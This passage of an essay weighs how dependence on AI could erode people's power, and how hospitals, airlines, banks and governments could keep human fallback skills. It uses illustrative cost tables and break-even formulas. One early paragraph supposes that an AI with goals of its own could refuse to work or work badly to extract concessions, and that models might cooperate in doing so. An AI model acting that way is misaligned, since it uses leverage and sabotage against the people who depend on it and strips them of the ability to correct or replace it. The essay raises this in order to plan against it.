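Fines and trade threats work on companies and countries, but they don't help if a model behaves badly and its developers don't know how to correct it. People then have to decide whether to stop using it, and the more they would lose by doing so, the more bad behaviour they will tolerate.

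Suppose a fault in the hospital's model costs it $3 million a year. If switching off the model would cost $10 million, the hospital might sensibly keep it running for years. If the hospital could replace it with a sound model for $300,000, it would recover the expense in about five weeks. The faulty model can stay in use without making demands or tending to resist shutdown, because people keep it running for their own reasons.

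An AI system that pursued goals of its own could use this dependence more directly, by refusing to work or by working badly until it got what it wanted. Competing models would limit its leverage as competing suppliers do, unless they had the same goals or chose to cooperate with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not count delegation alone as a loss of human power, since people may keep the right to decide, have replacements available, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. The dependent hospital still has the legal right to switch off its model, but it can hardly use that right without a replacement.

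The same problem could affect a government that wanted to restrain AI development as a whole. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers how governments might lose the ability to do so. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The argument about dependence has three steps:

1. People come to rely on AI in the economy, the military and daily life, and investors build data centres on the assumption that it will keep improving.
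2. The most visible costs of restraint therefore grow, while its benefits remain a matter of avoiding future harm.
3. Governments then face public opposition to restraint, even if the risks of continuing are greater than the costs of stopping.

Barnett proposes halting new development while existing systems keep running. Countries would ban training runs above a certain size and gather their AI chips in data centres that inspectors could monitor. The hospital could keep its billing model and would lose only the improvements it had expected. Developers could still do some small or narrow training runs, which might be enough to keep the model up to date with insurers' codes.

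The claim that a dependent society cannot restrain AI is much weaker if a halt stops only the development of better models and leaves existing systems running. Such a halt would cost much less than a shutdown, although investors who had counted on better models would still lose money and lobby against it.

The plan works only while existing models are safe enough to keep. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. If an existing model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters. Countries that did not trust the monitoring might have to turn off all their chips, as Barnett acknowledges, and lose the economic benefits of the models they already had. A dependent society would lose fairly little from an early halt, but could lose almost everything AI does for it if the halt came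 after a dangerous model existed.

### What people can withhold

A strike puts pressure on an employer by depriving it of the strikers' labor, and it fails if the employer can easily replace them. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, workers would not be missed, so people would no longer be able to put pressure on employers by striking, just as they became unable to do without the machines.

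Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from the workplace to society as a whole. Their argument does not require any AI system to seek power:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
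3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

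In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Most people can influence what the economy produces because they earn and spend money. If AI took over their work, they would lose that influence unless someone gave them another income. Kulveit and colleagues think people could still grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a harsher version of this scenario, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy.

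Being needed has often brought people very little influence. Plantation owners in the American South could not have grown cotton without enslaved workers, but they could use violence against anyone who refused to work. Workers gain influence when they are both needed and free to stop working. If AI makes them unnecessary, they will lose influence, but how much they lose also depends on their legal rights, which don't end as soon as AI can do their jobs.

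### States that live on oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) look for evidence in countries that get most of their income from natural resources. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten whoever is in charge. A government funded by oil has less need of its people's taxes, so it gains less from educating them. They expect income from AI to have a stronger effect of the same kind, because oil companies still need some workers and oil fields run dry, whereas AI could also replace soldiers and officials.

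Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

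Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they feel threatened. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. If they are right, the comparison gives Drago and Laine some support, because a ruler with AI soldiers and AI police would have less to fear from a rebellion. But it also means that how a state treats its people doesn't depend only on their economic value.

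Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and treats its citizens very well, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Political scientists still disagree about how often resource wealth damages government. Most published studies find some harm, but some credible ones find none, or find it only in certain periods and places. Many researchers think the damage depends on how freely rulers can spend the money when it first comes in. This suggests that a country with strong courts and elections before AI income arrives has a much better chance of avoiding this damage than one that hopes to build them later.

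Drago and Laine also suggest testing their prediction by tracking the share of state revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average rich country. If it rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would be relying on AI companies much as oil states rely on oil.

### Owners and voters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post of rough notes, challenges Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument on the grounds that people can own what they do not produce. If AI systems do all the work but earn no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could take more than half in tax.

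The post acknowledges that most people could lose power this way, since only a few own much capital, but argues that everyone probably would not. The presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies are a small group, and their AI systems, if truthful, could warn them that they were about to lose control. The post therefore accepts the argument only where AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users do not share, or where power becomes concentrated among people. It estimates that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

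This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But to a former billing clerk with no shares, it may hardly matter whether power has passed to machines or to a few hundred owners. The difference matters more for government policy. Better-aligned AI would help against machines with the wrong goals, but it could make a small group of owners more powerful by giving them perfectly obedient workers.

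The post also suggests waiting, because people can study and correct a gradual problem as it appears. That is reasonable for laws and taxes, which a parliament can change in a year, but less so for skills, because of the timing problem Collingridge described.

Voters can also keep control of things they don't produce. Retired people do little paid work, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, partly because retired people vote and everyone else hopes to retire. A population without jobs might vote itself an income from AI in the same way. But pensioners have always relied on human workers to pay taxes and human officials to carry out the law, so their success doesn't prove that votes would be enough if AI did the work of both.

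Who gains power would depend largely on whether an elected government could enforce its decisions against the companies running the AI. A company might respond to a heavy tax by threatening to stop the service. A government with the data centres on its own territory could then take them over and keep the models running, if it had engineers who could operate them without the company's help. Hegseth made a similar threat when he threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. A government that rented its AI from abroad could tax the company's local sales but would have no data centres to take over.

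## How societies could keep the ability to work without AI

A government that took over an AI company's data centres would need engineers to run them, and a hospital that switched off a faulty billing model would need clerks to do the billing. No country could afford a human substitute for everything AI might do, so planners have to decide which functions must continue without it, at what level, for how long, and who would do the work. Spare suppliers and backup models can deal with most short failures, and a halt to new development would leave existing systems running. Human workers therefore matter most as a fallback when every suitable model is faulty or forbidden at the same time.

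### A plan for one hospital

American hospitals already plan for cyberattacks that disable their computers. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits them, told them to prepare for four weeks or longer without life-critical technology, according to HealthITSecurity's *Joint Commission Releases Guidance on Preserving Patient Safety After Cyberattack*. The commission's list of services to keep running includes pharmacy, medical records, laboratories and radiology. Its *Sentinel Event Alert on cybersecurity in healthcare* (2023) adds that all staff have to prepare, including those outside the IT department.

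Hospitals usually need three to four weeks to restore critical systems after a cyberattack, according to John Riggi of the American Hospital Association in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals should prepare for a month of downtime after cyberattack*. Plans for working without an AI model would need to cover a longer period if the law banned the model or people stopped trusting it, because technicians could not bring it back into use.

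The pharmacy has to check drug doses from the first hour, at nearly its full level, so the people already on duty must be able to do it. Billing can wait for days, and after that the necessary level depends on the hospital's cash. If income normally equals spending, the share of its usual income that the hospital must keep collecting is:

s = 1 − C/T

C is the number of days its cash would last with no income, and T is the number of days until new clerks are ready.

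| Cash lasts (C) | New clerks ready after (T) | Share of income needed meanwhile (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 180 days | 67% |
| 60 days | 90 days | 33% |
| 120 days | 180 days | 33% |
| 180 days | 180 days | None |

Suppose the hospital has sixty days of cash and needs six months to train clerks. Suppose too that the largest fifth of its claims brings in two-thirds of its income, and that each of these claims takes one and a half times as long to process as an average one. Twelve people could then keep the hospital solvent, instead of the original forty. In normal times, four of them could supervise the AI and eight could work in other departments, provided all twelve stay in practice. The hospital could also ask insurers to agree in advance to a much simpler bill for emergencies, which would reduce how many people it needs and how skilled they must be.

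### What pilots have to practise

Aviation has the longest experience of making people practise work that a machine normally does. US federal regulations (eCFR, *Pilots*) require airline pilots to fly by hand in a simulator every two years, practising slow flight, false airspeed readings, stalls, and an instrument departure and arrival. Every three years, they must also practise recovering from a bounced landing.

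The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, gives airlines non-binding advice on hand flying. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) says that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and recommends that airlines encourage them to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time. The captain decides when, and can consider the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The paper advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots may do well in a familiar exercise without having the underlying skill, so it recommends that airlines add surprises.

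The FAA's advice on manual flying includes no measurements of whether pilots who follow it improve. Casner and colleagues found some indirect support for the advice when they tested sixteen pilots, who did worst at the navigation they hadn't practised. That experiment appeared in 2014, months after the FAA published the simulator rule, so it provides little evidence about the rule's effects. Repeating it with today's pilots would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether compulsory practice works.

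### Practice, junior posts and paper

Park and colleagues used their equation for forgetting to simulate compulsory practice, so the equation's faults affect these results too. With AI at 90% of human ability, average skill ended at 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the simulated people did 20% of their tasks without AI, it ended at 0.305. That is less than a third of full skill, though they describe it as preserving most of human capability. Skill passed 0.5, their threshold for resilience, only when people did 40% of tasks without AI. These results are predictions from a model, not findings about real workers.

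The paper estimates that productivity falls by about 20% on days without AI, so one such day in a five-day week would reduce the week's output by 4%. Its own numbers imply a larger loss if output is proportional to ability. Someone with a skill of 0.305 would then produce about a third as much as an AI at 0.9, so one day a week without AI would reduce the week's output by about 13%.

A hospital might do better to have a few clerks process claims without AI full time than to have many clerks do it occasionally. Eight clerks who do all their work by hand would handle the same share of claims as forty who each work by hand one day a week. The eight would stay fully competent and could teach others in an emergency.

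Those clerks will eventually leave, so the hospital also needs junior posts. If each of its twelve fallback clerks stays for ten years, it has to train six new people every five years. At the earlier price of $20,000 each, training would cost $24,000 a year. It is harder to reserve real claims for the juniors, who may never learn to process claims if they only check an AI's work. The evidence for keeping junior posts consists mostly of Ide's theory and experiments on learners, and includes no comparison of professions that kept their junior posts with those that didn't.

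Written procedures and printed records cost less than either. Park and colleagues recommend documentation as well as apprenticeships. But a manual contains little tacit knowledge, and it goes out of date whenever insurers revise their codes. Staff also have to know how to use it. Jim Kendig of the Joint Commission said of backup and paper systems that "you have to practice it often", according to HealthITSecurity.

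Switching off the billing AI for one working day a year would test whether the plan works, but would reduce that day's output. Everyone would have to take part, because a voluntary rehearsal, like the studies by METR and by Oh and colleagues, would probably miss the people who expected to cope badly. Even a compulsory one-day rehearsal would miss problems that take weeks to appear, such as a growing backlog and exhausted staff.

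Real outages serve as extra rehearsals. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes how Microsoft's office services were down for about a day on 12 November 2026 and the FAA stopped all departing flights for more than four hours the next day. Neither failure has a known link to AI, but any organisation that recorded which of its work stopped on those days now has a list of what it cannot do without its computers.

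### What the rules ask of banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to prepare for the loss of their technology. They must identify which functions depend on outside suppliers and test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must keep spare computing capacity. For critical or important functions, they also need a tested plan for leaving each supplier, by moving to another or bringing the service in-house. Contracts for these functions must require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. That would help a bank whose supplier wanted to end the contract, but it might not help if a foreign government ordered the supplier to stop.

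DORA's rules on continuity, backups and leaving suppliers cover AI as they cover other software, though they don't mention AI by name. They don't require staff to be able to do the work by hand, so a bank can bring a service in-house by running a similar model on its own computers.

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, explains how it thinks DORA applies to AI in *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025). It recommends that firms make sure they can export their models, training data and settings, and that they store copies independently of the cloud provider. BaFin also warns that a provider's proprietary AI features can make leaving much slower and more expensive. The guidance is non-binding, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026). Its advice on recovery and exit covers systems and suppliers, but not the possibility of staff taking over.

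A bank could have two AI suppliers and an excellent plan for leaving either one, but still have no employee who can assess a loan if both models make the same mistake. Regulators could greatly reduce this risk by requiring banks to process a sample of loans without AI once a year and report how long it took.

### Why firms let spare skills go

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a long AI failure that would cost an unprepared hospital $10 million. A team of twelve, practised in working without AI, would prevent that loss, so the team is worth $100,000 a year to the hospital. But practice and training cost $300,000 a year. The team could also train recruits from nine neighbouring hospitals after a failure, which is worth $50,000 a year to each of them. The team's total value is therefore $550,000 a year, more than its cost, but the hospital that pays for it loses $200,000 a year.

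In a competitive trade, a firm that paid anyway would have to charge more than its rivals and would lose customers, as the translation agency would if it rehired its translators. Managers also risk little by cutting the team, because with a 1% chance of failure each year, they have a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. If they expect the government to rescue every hospital in an emergency, they have even less reason to prepare.

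Firms keep some spare skills without being required to. A hospital that stood to lose $40 million in a failure would gain $400,000 a year from the team and would pay for it. Markets provide too little fallback mainly when much of the harm from a failure would fall on people outside the firm.

### Mandates, subsidies and reserves

| Remedy | How it could work for billing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
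| Mandate | Every hospital must keep a team that can pass a yearly test without AI | Hospitals that have cheaper ways to cope must pay too |
| Subsidy | The government pays a little over $200,000 a year for each team | Some of the money goes to teams that hospitals would have kept anyway |
| Reserve | Former clerks practise for a week a year and return in an emergency | Their skills are rustier, and they eventually retire |

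If the law requires firms to stay able to work without AI, all the competitors it covers bear the cost, so none of them loses customers to the others by being prepared. Foreign competitors outside the law avoid that cost. Firms also have a reason to do the least that will pass, so inspectors would have to test staff with unfamiliar cases instead of reading the firms' plans.

A reserve is probably the cheapest remedy for billing. Since one faulty model could stop all ten hospitals at once, the region would need 120 reservists, twelve for each. Paying each reservist $40 an hour for a week's practice a year would cost $1,600, so the reserve would cost $192,000 a year, less than one hospital's permanent team. Nobody knows whether a week a year is enough practice. A reserve would not work for checking drug doses, because patients could not wait for the reservists to arrive. A mandate covering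 the staff already on duty makes more sense there.

### When practice does more harm than good

Having doctors work without AI to maintain their skills can harm patients if the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose a country's hospitals take 100,000 scans a year, and that AI misses two cancers in every thousand scans while a practised doctor misses three. If doctors read a fifth of the scans without AI, they miss 20 more cancers a year than the AI would have.

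If doctors were out of practice, they might miss ten cancers in every thousand scans, compared with three for doctors who regularly work without AI. In a three-month AI failure covering 25,000 scans, regular practice would then prevent 175 missed cancers. But it would also cause 20 extra missed cancers every year, so hospitals would need to expect such a failure about once every nine years to justify it. If the yearly risk were 1%, practising would cause more than ten times as many missed cancers as it prevented.

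Doctors could practise working without AI and avoid most of the harm to patients by reading a scan first and then letting the AI check it. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the main drawback is the extra time it takes the doctor. Airlines use simulators so that pilots can practise without endangering passengers, and advisers to the FAA recommended a formal risk assessment of hand flying on passenger flights. Practising without AI is harder to justify for work that nobody can rehearse safely or have an AI check afterwards.

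A broader objection is that people have always let old skills go, and were usually right to. A bank employee practising long division could be doing something useful instead. The money spent on maintaining old skills might also do more good if it went towards making AI failures rarer.

### Deciding which skills to keep

The first step is to compare how long people would take to relearn the work with how long everyone else can wait for it. By that comparison, long division isn't worth practising. If relearning would take too long, there may still be a cheaper way to buy time, such as more cash or a simpler procedure. When there isn't, the remaining question is how likely a failure has to be before the skill is worth its cost:

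p = c/(L₀ − L₁)

Here c is the yearly cost of keeping the skill, including any harm done by practising. L₀ is the loss in a failure if nobody has the skill, and L₁ is the loss if people have kept it. The skill is worth keeping if the yearly chance of a failure is higher than p. The figures for the power grid are invented, like the others:

| Skill | Yearly cost | Harm prevented in a failure | Break-even chance per year |
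|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, counting only the hospital's own loss | $300,000 | $10 million | 3% |
| Billing, counting all ten hospitals | $300,000 | $55 million | 0.5% |
| Running a power grid by hand | $50 million | $500 billion | 0.01% |
| Reading scans, with practice on real patients | 20 missed cancers | 175 missed cancers | 11% |

Nobody can accurately estimate the chance of a long AI failure, but people who disagree about it may still agree on some precautions. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% a year and someone who puts it at 2% should both want engineers who can run the power grid without AI, though they would disagree about whether the billing team should also be able to work without it.

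The chance of a failure should include deliberate shutdowns, such as a government order to stop using a faulty model. Fallback capacity also makes a regulator's threat to suspend a faulty model credible, a benefit the formula leaves out.

A country may still want a few people to keep practicing a skill that fails this test, because it can rebuild a profession far faster from 100 experts than from none. At the billing team's cost of $25,000 per person, keeping 100 people in practice would cost $2.5 million a year.
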